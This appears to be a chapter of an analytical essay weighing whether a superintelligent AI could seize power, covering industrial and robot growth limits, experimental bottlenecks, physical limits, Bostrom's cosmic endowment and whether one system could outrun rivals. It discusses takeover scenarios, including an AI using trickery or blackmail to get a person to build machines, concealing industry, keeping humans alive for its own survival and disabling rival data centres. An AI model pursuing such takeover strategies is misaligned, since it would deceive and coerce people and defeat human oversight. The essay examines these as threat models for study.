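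Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made energy and cost central to their case against rapid change. They estimated the probability that AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and divided the problem into ten steps. In their view, computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, so AI could be cheap enough only if it needed far fewer calculations than a brain does. They thought this was possible, but gave the cost step a probability of only 16%. They gave the invention and mass production of good cheap robots 60%, and a sufficient increase in chips and power 46%. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten steps, they got 0.4%.

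Much of the cost argument has since failed. In the AI Security Institute's hardest network test, GPT-6.2 Astra, at about $11 an hour, did work that few human experts could do. AI also became useful across a wide range of mental work with less than a brain's worth of computing, at least by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' count. If we treat their steps about algorithms, learning speed and running cost as certain and keep the rest of their numbers, their overall probability rises from 0.4% to about 10%. The remaining obstacles are largely physical and political. Their doubts about robots and chip plants have held up better than their doubts about AI's ability to do mental work, and they also included the risks of regulation and of a war over Taiwan, where most AI chips come from.

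### Robots that build robots

To build its own industry, an AI would need machines. Researchers at Forethought use the term *industrial explosion* for the growth that could follow if robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations to supply them. Today a country gains little by building factories it can't staff. If factories could also produce their own workers, a labor shortage would no longer limit growth, and each round of building would increase the capacity for the next.

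Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold by bringing ordinary workers and firms closer to the best ones. Robots then take over the physical work, and eventually very small machines do the building. The essay estimates the speed of the robot phase by comparing the value of a factory's buildings and equipment with what it produces:

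doubling time ≈ value of the physical capital / value added per year

American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay gives both figures in billions, but the ratio is the same). At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much capital as they already had. If new factories started producing as soon as they were finished, growth would compound and capital would double in 1.4 years. The next table compares this with other estimates.

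| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Value produced by American factories | About 2 years, or 1 year or less if AI runs them much better |
| Time a humanoid robot takes to earn its own cost | 5 months at first sight, about 1 year after corrections |
| What 402 American industries buy from one another | About 1 year, or somewhat under 2 with construction delays |
| Energy that machines use, compared with the energy needed to make them | About 4 months to 3 years |

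The estimate based on purchases between industries comes from Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used government tables that record, for example, how much electricity and machinery an aluminium smelter needs. Assuming no new technology, he calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and nearly all output went into more production. Growth would barely slow even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small part of the total.

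According to a commenter on *The Industrial Explosion*, industrial machinery takes roughly 100 million joules per kilogram to make and uses 1 to 10 watts per kilogram when it runs. At those rates, it takes between four months and three years to use as much energy as went into making it. This estimate agrees with the other three, which is encouraging because it does not depend on prices. But all four assume that the machines spend their time making more machines. Davidson, a Forethought researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that people now consume about 80% of what the economy produces. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long.

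Doubling times could also get shorter, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. Based on experience in other industries, the Forethought essay estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robot population. If the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. The total never exceeds six years. In that time the robot population could grow a billionfold, from about 100,000 humanoids to the essay's energy limit of 100 trillion. If the growth rate took five doublings to double instead of three, this would take ten years. The calculation assumes that improvements never become harder to find, as does the equation for intelligence that reaches infinity after 18 months. In *When will AI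 transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week.

Several critics doubted even the first doubling. One pointed out that a solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy used to make it, so a solar-powered factory could not copy itself much faster. Another participant replied that this holds for present panels, and that some living plants double in days on sunlight alone. That is a fair point about physics, but it does not help an AI that has to start with the panels we have. Robots could use electricity from existing power stations at first, so the energy limit would matter more later.

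Another critic objected that new mines take too long to open. Exploration and feasibility studies usually take more than ten years, planning and permits almost two, and construction another 2.6. Davidson answered that slow construction need not slow the growth rate, because an economy that doubled every year could start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works if planners know in advance what they will need and where the ore is, so it is harder to apply to the years spent exploring. But mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so the economy could spend many times more on it without slowing much.

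Binder expects cheap oil to run out after a few doublings. Solar and nuclear power could replace it, and the doubling time would rise towards two years. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, is less optimistic about materials. Advanced technology could recover almost any scarce mineral that people have scattered through the environment, but this might take an enormous amount of energy. Pueyo thinks that superintelligence would loosen the limits on growth at first, but that rapid growth could soon reach the new limits.

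Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before more workers were needed. This is Amdahl's law again, with f at 5%. He assumes that people could move freely from the automated tasks to the others, which may not hold if the remaining tasks need rare skills. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) include such bottlenecks among nine arguments against a tenfold rise in economic growth, which they assess only tentatively.

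Growth would start slowly in any case, because there are so few robots. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, though most of the robots were for research and marketing. If robots suddenly became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible, but even at 10 million a year, building a billion would take a century.

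Denain and Rivière found that cameras, batteries and most other parts would not hold back production of humanoid robots. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai car plant began trial production eight months after construction started, but a similar plant in the West usually takes more than two years. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers are in charge and leave out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence might do better. Their wartime examples show how much determination alone can achieve. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

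By late 2026 robots were useful in narrow settings but far from running an economy. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid using its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If the failures were independent, that robot would complete 20 picks in a row only 44% of the time, so someone would have to stand by. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Only 20 months earlier, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. Better control software could spread to every existing robot within hours, but there would still be very few robots.

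### Waiting for experiments

An AI could use all the electricity and robots it needed and still have to find out how the world works. Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour or land. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and more pilots do not help once the planes run out. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way when intelligence is plentiful:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
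- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have many theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of cleverness can remove.

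Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time an AI could get around many of them, for instance by developing a laboratory test that replaces months of animal experiments. He also assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect human constraints. An AI trying to seize power might ignore them, though it would risk being noticed.

In biology, he thinks the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more, which would correspond to an f of at most about 0.1. One of his reasons is that people often could have made such discoveries much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They lacked the idea, which more intelligence might have supplied. This is good evidence that experiments were not always what held biology back. It is weaker evidence of how fast biology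 could go if ideas were plentiful, because experiments might then become the main delay.

A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* questions how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided, especially if AI becomes much more capable than the systems Amodei has in mind. This is a reason to be unsure how long the delay would be. But the claim that a superintelligence could take over within days requires the bottlenecks to disappear almost completely, and our uncertainty doesn't show that they would.

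AI's results in 2026 show how much its speed depends on the field. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it out in full. Dozens of Claude agents under one researcher produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are. The result came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

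In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody knew in early October what the system did. (A former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work his old team had shared with Claude.) The agents had searched records of experiments that people had already done, but learning the system's function would require new ones. If those took four weeks, the search would be only 3% of the total time, and making it a million times faster would save less than a day.

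Computer simulation could replace some experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, in some ways the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, explains why simulation may not always be enough. A simulation can run faster than reality when it combines effects that scientists already understand. To discover a new property of a material, it usually has to model the material in much finer detail, which often makes it slower than reality. If the underlying process is unknown, the AI must also test many possible explanations. AlphaFold also had the advantage of learning from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

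Takahashi made this point in a paper he first presented in Japanese in 2018. The paper lists six constraints that might keep any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

| Constraint | What might hold the AI back |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | It may need people to tell it what to do in unfamiliar situations |
| Self-improvement | It may fail to find a better design for itself that runs on the same computers |
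| Energy efficiency | Computing takes a certain minimum of energy |
| Physical infrastructure | New hardware needs experiments, which take as long as the physical process does |
| Relative advantage | It has to predict its opponents faster and further ahead than they can respond |
| Locality | Signals take time to travel between its parts |

Takahashi argues that one AI could dominate the world only if it overcame or avoided all six constraints. Autonomy is a much weaker constraint now than in 2018, since agents can work for days on loosely defined projects. AI also contributes a good deal to improving AI, though people still direct the work. Physical infrastructure is the constraint that has changed least. An AI can improve its software on its existing computers, but it has to wait as long as anyone else for a better kind of chip.

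*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experiments and equipment would slow research, but still forecasts a century's progress in a decade. It allows for these delays by assuming that research effort would have to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and predicts that AI will provide far more than that. This reasoning implies that more thought can always make up for waiting. That is reasonable where thought leads to better experiments, but more research effort can't shorten a year-long test that nothing can replace.

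They also argue that slow fields cannot hold back average progress. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and simulation-based research might advance enough to add up to a century of progress. But the leverage argument depends on progress in the particular technologies an AI's plan requires, not on the average. An AI that needs a robot factory or a new weapon cannot use theorems instead, so it must wait for the slowest of those technologies. A plan that depends mainly on hacking and persuasion would avoid most of these delays.

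### Existing industry and molecular manufacturing

Bostrom answers the objection about physical delays by arguing that an AI could use the industry people have already built, and that it might find a technology that makes most of it unnecessary.

Existing industry gives an AI with money a large head start. But money does not make a chip plant run faster, and when memory chips are sold out, the AI must outbid other customers or wait. Large projects are also hard to hide. The IEA already tracks AI data centre construction by satellite, so a secret industrial base with its own power stations is hardly plausible. An AI could build openly if people thought it was working for them, but it would then depend on their continued trust.

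People also keep the present system running. An AI that killed or alienated them too early would lose the technicians who repair its power lines and the workers who make its spare parts. By Denain and Rivière's figures, robots could not replace those people for years. Until they could, an AI that cared about its own survival would have good reason to keep human society working.

In Box 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives an example of a shortcut, which he credits to Yudkowsky. The AI designs the parts of a tiny, primitive machine and orders them online from commercial laboratories. It then uses payment, trickery or blackmail to get one person to assemble them. This machine builds a more capable one, which builds another, until the AI has atomically precise molecular manufacturing, a technology Bostrom had already written about in 2003. Very small machines could in principle copy themselves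 much faster than a factory can, so the AI could go from one human helper to its own industry without mines, chip plants or a large workforce. If the scenario worked, energy and materials would hardly delay a takeover.

Researchers have disputed for decades whether molecular manufacturing is possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that no machine could place atoms one by one, as the idea seemed to require, because its fingers would also be made of atoms and would be too thick and too sticky. Drexler replied in 2003 that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already contain working molecular machines. Smalley accepted the example of cells but thought it showed how limited such machines are. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that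 nobody could reliably predict what these systems could eventually do.

Cells prove that small machines can copy themselves, but not that such machines could make whatever an AI wanted. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* added that living things multiply quickly partly because their food already contains complicated parts, as if a factory could find its components ready-made. A machine that had to start from raw minerals would need far more energy and time.

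Even if molecular manufacturing is possible, the AI in Box 6 would have to get each machine in Bostrom's series right after very few tests, using data that people had collected for other purposes. Engineers normally reach a working design through many failures, and each of these machines would be the first of its kind. Davidson includes very small machines in his own forecast, but he expects them only after a lot of time to experiment and does not imagine an AI designing them from theory alone. If he is right, an AI would first need laboratories, equipment and probably robots, and it would have to keep control of them until the experiments were finished.

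## What the laws of physics allow in the long run

Physical laws would limit even an AI that had solved every engineering problem, whereas a shortage of chips or robots lasts only until somebody builds more. The limits that matter most for its power are the speed of light, the energy it takes to erase information, and the energy that stars give out. Bostrom uses them to estimate how fast a mind could think and how much a superintelligence could eventually do with the reachable universe.

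### Light, heat and starlight

Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, and no signal can go faster. People hardly notice the delay on Earth, but a mind a million times faster than ours would. A signal in optical fibre takes a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, which would feel like 28 hours to such a mind. Bostrom compares this to a jet flight, and expects that very fast minds working together would share a building. An AI that thought extremely fast could not spread over a planet and remain one closely connected mind.

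The energy limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who worked out in 1961 what it costs to erase information. When a computer resets a memory cell and keeps no record of what the cell held, it must release at least this much heat for each bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9×10^-21 joules. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.5×10^-12 joules per calculation, roughly 500 million times as much. The real gap is smaller because one calculation erases many bits, but chips could still become much more energy-efficient.

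A computer can get below the room-temperature figure by working somewhere cold, provided it can send its heat somewhere at least as cold. It can also avoid most erasures by computing reversibly, keeping enough information at each step to run the calculation backwards. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error usually means erasing bits. Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, included error correction among the physical limits on planet-sized computers, along with heat and signal delay.

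The Sun gives out 3.8×10^26 watts, about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. An AI that stayed on Earth could use very little of this. Pueyo points out that waste heat would eventually limit growth here, even if the energy came from nuclear fusion or solar panels in space. Using sixty times as much energy as we do now would add about 1% to the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun and warm the surface by roughly 0.7°C, before any feedbacks. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in six years, and after ten years the warming would exceed 10°C.

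### A millionfold speedup

Bostrom supports his claim that a mind could run at least a million times faster than a human brain with three comparisons:

- Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals.
- Transistors switch more than a million times as often as neurons fire.
- Each signal at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, gives off more than a million times as much heat as thermodynamics requires.

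A much faster brain would overheat unless each signal used less energy. If an artificial brain used as much energy per signal as ours and ran a million times faster, it would need 20 million watts instead of 20, and a machine the size of a skull would melt. If each signal took a millionth of the energy, the faster machine would still need only 20 watts. The human brain sends roughly 10^14 synaptic signals a second, so each uses about 2×10^-13 joules, about 70 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

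These comparisons are between components, and a mind may need many component steps for one thought. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online discussion of this objection, one contributor calculated that running GPT-4 at such speeds would take about 2,400 times the hardware it reportedly used, even with purpose-built chips. The contributor inferred that an escaped AI on ordinary computers would be hopelessly slow compared with the AIs hunting it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes the more cautious claim that an AI could still think 10,000 times faster than a person if replacing each neural spike took a thousand transistor operations.

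Landauer's minimum is also very hard to reach. Erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes perhaps fifty times as much energy, and sending the result along a wire can take far more. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* records a debate over Cannell's claim that the brain is close to the best practical compromise between size, speed, heat and energy for a 10-watt computer. One participant accepted this but thought it did little to rule out a rapid takeoff. That seems right, because an AI doesn't have to run on 10 watts. A data centre can supply millions of times as much power as a brain gets, so even an inefficient AI could be very fast.

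The ultimate physical limits are much further off. Bostrom cites physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", an imaginary computer that could run a brain emulation 3.8×10^29 times faster than a biological brain. Nobody expects to build it, and Bostrom uses it only to show that basic physics rules out very little.

### The cosmic endowment

Bostrom calls the matter and energy that a civilization from Earth could eventually use its *cosmic endowment*. To reach it, the civilization would send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that make copies of themselves from the material they find. The supply is finite because the universe is expanding ever faster and carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Bostrom estimates in Box 7 how much computing the endowment could support:

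1. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2×10^20 stars.
2. A Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding a star, could capture most of its output and power about 10^47 operations a second.
3. All the stars together could therefore power about 10^67 operations a second.
4. A typical star shines steadily for about 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years, which gives 10^85 operations in total.
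5. Emulating a human brain takes about 10^18 operations a second, so a life of 100 years takes about 10^27. The endowment could support 10^58 such lives.

Bostrom's figure for one star follows almost directly from Landauer's limit. Dividing the Sun's output by 2.9×10^-21 joules, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at room temperature, gives 1.3×10^47 erased bits a second. His figure therefore corresponds to a computer that wastes no energy and erases one bit per operation. Without his rounding, the final answer is about 6×10^57 lives, which makes no practical difference.

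The next table gives the assumption behind each factor and how much it could change the result.

| Factor | Bostrom's figure | Assumption | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable stars | 2×10^20 | Probes travel at 99% of light speed, and no aliens have taken the stars | About 30 times fewer at half light speed; far fewer if aliens are common |
| Operations per second from one star | 10^47 | Computers work close to Landauer's limit | Many orders of magnitude either way |
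| Usable lifetime | 10^18 seconds | Stars shine steadily and the computers last as long | Small for the stars, since dimmer ones last longer; unknown for the computers |
| Operations for a 100-year life | 10^27 | An emulation needs 10^18 operations a second | Several orders of magnitude either way |

Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. His earlier paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, while the note about Lloyd's laptop in *Superintelligence* uses 1.4×10^21. The cosmic endowment described in Box 7 could support about 10^62 lives at the lowest figure and about 4×10^54 at the highest.

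Yudkowsky (2017), in *Cosmic endowment*, counted twice as many reachable stars as Bostrom but allowed only 10^42 operations a second for each. His entry, written for the online encyclopedia Arbital, arrives at about 10^54 years of human-equivalent life. Bostrom's 10^58 centuries are 10^60 years, a million times more, and most of the difference comes from the computing power of one star. (Yudkowsky's entry also seems to lose a factor of ten in dividing that power by the needs of one mind.)

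The true total could also be much larger, as Bostrom expects. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic argue that a civilization that waited for the universe to cool could get up to 10^30 times as much computation from the same energy. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain, because the universe already has other places to put the disorder that erasing bits creates. Commenters on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an online reprint of Box 7, mention an upper bound of about 10^120 operations, which Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived from the expansion of the universe. The commenters also discuss Hanson's theory that other fast-expanding civilizations may fill much of space, and one suggests dividing Bostrom's estimate by a thousand to allow for this.

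Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives is an estimate of how many could exist, which is very different from how many we should expect. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates the expected number of future lives at about 10^30. But even a one in 10^28 chance of reaching 10^58 lives would add 10^30 to the expected number, so the result depends on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

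### Settling space, and how long it would take

*Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, argues that reaching other galaxies would take little energy compared with what a star produces. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in an interview with Sandberg, the paper concludes that building Dyson spheres and launching probes at distant galaxies become "quite feasible" with better automation and some other technological advances. A later paper, *Space races*, describes how a civilization would use a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. The probes would then repeat the process to settle the stars inside each one.

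A rough calculation shows that the Sun could supply enough energy to send spacecraft to other galaxies. A one-tonne spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light carries about 5.5×10^20 joules, nearly as much energy as humanity uses in a year. If the stars Bostrom considers reachable lie in two billion galaxies, sending one such craft to each would take as much energy as the Sun gives out in 48 minutes. A real launch would waste energy, and the craft would need some way to slow down on arrival. Even if this multiplied the energy needed by a thousand, the total would be about a month of the Sun's output.

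The journeys would take much longer. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. Nearly all of the 10^85 operations would therefore happen millions or billions of years from now, too late to help an AI win a conflict on Earth. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) also raises the question of how distant probes could send matter or energy back.

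A small part of the endowment is enough to show that physics allows far more than human-level power. By Bostrom's figures, the Sun alone could run 10^29 emulated people at once, more than a billion billion times the present population. If that figure were a billion times too high, there would still be more than ten billion emulations for every living person. This is a good argument against the view that human intelligence is close to the physical maximum.

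We can't infer from a high physical limit on power how soon anyone could approach it. The laws of physics allowed nuclear weapons in ancient Rome, but nobody there could build one. An AI would need an enormous industry in space before it could surround the Sun with solar collectors, and it couldn't use the finished structure's energy to build its first factory or survive its first conflict with people. How soon it could overpower anyone depends on the delays it faces on Earth and on what its opponents do in the meantime.

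### The wise-singleton sustainability threshold

Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold is the level of ability that would be enough to eventually obtain most of the cosmic endowment. It applies to a system that is patient, has no opponents, and guards against existential risks (threats to a civilization's survival or long-term potential).

In Bostrom's picture, a wise singleton ends up either extinct or astronomically capable. A species with too few members soon dies out. With somewhat greater abilities, it may survive long enough to gain more, depending on luck. Above a certain threshold of ability, a wise singleton will almost certainly keep gaining until it approaches the physical limits. Bostrom thinks the gap between bare survival and this threshold may be quite small, and he suggests that humanity passed the threshold long ago.

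The threshold is low because a wise singleton could put off dangerous technologies for thousands of years with little risk or loss. Natural disasters would probably not destroy it in the meantime. Newberry cites an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is probably below one in 87,000 a year. At that rate, humanity would have an 89% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Waiting would also forfeit very little of the endowment. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose about one part in 500,000.

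This argument depends heavily on the singleton being wise. Newberry also cites Ord's estimate of a 17% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, most of it from human technology. If that risk continued for 10,000 years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about one in 120 million. The difference between that and 89% comes almost entirely from how people use their abilities, since a wise singleton could have the same tools and knowledge as we do.

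The condition that there are no opponents is just as important. It rules out wars, arms races, anyone who might switch the system off, and competition for space. Hanson has argued that competition for space would push settlers to spend more and more of their resources on expanding, which implies that even a successful expansion could leave much less to use afterwards. *Space races* discusses his argument.

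There is some tension in how Bostrom applies this condition to an AI on Earth. He says that a limited superintelligence would exceed the threshold if it could direct a human accomplice through an ordinary screen. This example treats people who can help the AI as part of its environment, although the definition leaves out anyone who might stop it. In practice, an AI that could reach helpers would also be surrounded by potential opponents.

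A singleton might also create opponents as it spread, because its distant settlements could not communicate with one another. Bostrom suggests having each probe check its software repeatedly and use error-correcting codes, so that random mutations practically never reach the next generation. This would work against copying errors, but it is less clear that it would stop an intelligent settlement from deliberately changing its goals after a million years of learning and reasoning.

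Human-level abilities might therefore be enough for an AI that already had no opponents, and it would have little reason to hurry. By Ord's estimate, it would lose one part in 100 million of the reachable universe by waiting fifty years. An AI with rivals would have more reason to hurry, because a rival that got ahead during those years might take the whole reachable universe.

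## Whether one system could outrun all its rivals

The leverage argument's sixth premise is that no rival or defender keeps pace with the first superintelligence. Without it, several systems might become powerful together and limit one another's power. If ten companies' systems became superintelligent in the same week, each might be able to outthink humanity but not defeat the other nine. Bostrom therefore considers in his fifth chapter whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate the world completely.

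### Leads and takeoff speeds

Bostrom first compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. A takeoff of months could go either way, and several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts many years. He estimates typical leads by looking at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

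| Technology | First superpower | Approximate lag before the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 months |

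Even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if progress speeds up towards the end. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, where the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. If a rival starts six months later, it is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes.

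Bostrom's equation for growth after the crossover shows how such a gap widens. In the next table, a hypothetical rival follows the same curve three months behind the leader.

| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 8 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 25 | 6 | 4 |
| 17.9 | 260 | 8 | 33 |

The two projects are close for more than a year, and then the leader pulls far ahead within weeks. But the rival is never more than three months behind, so the leader has about three months to use its advantage before the rival reaches the same level. In that time, the leader might disable the rival's computers, but it could hardly build an industry of its own. If growth levels off, the rival will catch up.

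Rivals can also copy the leader. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist riding into the wind while the others shelter behind. A follower that drops too far back loses the shelter, because it no longer understands the leader's methods well enough to imitate them. An AI might keep secrets better than a company, since it has no unhappy employees for competitors to hire or bribe. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the reading group's notes on this chapter, one participant wondered why a rival that had obtained the leader's code could not simply run it. Another suggested that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, or might lack suitable computers. These problems could explain a delay of weeks or months, which would be enough for the leader to outrun its rivals only in a fast takeoff.

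*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that one project might come to dominate even in a gradual takeoff. The idea has some force because if AI made everyone innovate ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. But Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument, and faster innovation should also help rivals catch up sooner.

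### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world with a single highest authority. That authority could be a dictatorship, a single AI, a democratic world government, or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely than a human government to use such an advantage this way.

An AI may be more willing than a government to attempt a takeover, partly because governments dislike large gambles. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion, even though it would break even on average. An AI whose only goal was to hold as much territory as possible would be indifferent at 10% and would accept the gamble at 11%, despite an 89% chance of losing everything. Human leaders may also refuse on moral grounds, or because they cannot predict how a takeover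 would turn out. They also have to worry about betrayal by their own allies, which a unified AI would not.

A government that could conquer its rivals only by killing millions of people has a strong reason to hold back. Bostrom suggests that with a large enough technological lead, it might disarm all other countries without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their arms. A takeover would then be more tempting for humans as well.

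These arguments show that an AI might lack human restraint, but developers might also train an AI to respect limits on what it may do. Taking control is also easier than keeping it forever. One member of the reading group pointed out that a second AI might survive unnoticed in some niche for thousands of years, or leave Earth at close to the speed of light. Another replied that the first AI could let others exist and step in only when one became too powerful. That would be less work than destroying them all, but would require very good surveillance.

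### The 10,000-fold problem

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a guest section to Grace's notes, doubted that a small group would ever get so far ahead. A group with better technology usually still does less research than the rest of the world combined. It can usually gain more by selling or leasing its technology than by keeping it to itself, which spreads the advantage. Christiano estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

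Even that would give the project an output of only $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world economy in 2014. Christiano acknowledged that this was a modest fraction and added that a thousandfold increase would leave the project smaller than the world's armed forces. The next table repeats the calculation for 2026, with world output rounded to $120 trillion and military spending to $3 trillion.

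| Project's annual budget | Increase needed to match all armed forces | Increase needed to match the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3,000 times | 120,000 times |
| $10 billion | 300 times | 12,000 times |
| $100 billion | 30 times | 1,200 times |

AI companies have grown so much since 2014 that the largest would need a much smaller jump. But a 1,200-fold increase is still about ten doublings, and the calculation assumes that nobody else becomes more productive in the meantime. If the company sold its AI to everyone, its customers would become more productive too. Grace wrote in her notes that all the copies of an AI could together be more capable than humanity without having a strategic advantage, because different people might control them and use them for different purposes.

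Christiano saw one way around the problem. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. This would only work if the change surprised investors, who would otherwise have funded the company's competitors. Companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which suggests that many people have expected the change.

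Another member of the reading group thought 10,000-fold was too strict. They said a project might need only a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that stealing on that scale requires being better at theft than everyone else, and that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, which needs soldiers and equipment. He thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the reverse.

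That seems right for a company with a public address and data centres that the police can enter. Bostrom also expects governments to nationalise any project they believe is close to a takeoff. But seizing the company would only transfer its advantage to a government, which would still have to control the AI. Officials might also learn of the danger too late.

To stay ahead, a leading AI has to stop only the few projects that could catch up with it. If five companies had systems close to its own, disabling their largest data centres would be far easier than outproducing the world. Control of a few key assets might therefore preserve its lead without giving it world domination, since it would still have to deal with governments and their weapons.

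### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known cases of a small force taking over a large state. Hernando Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa although he had an army of about forty thousand nearby. They collected a huge ransom and then executed him, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*.

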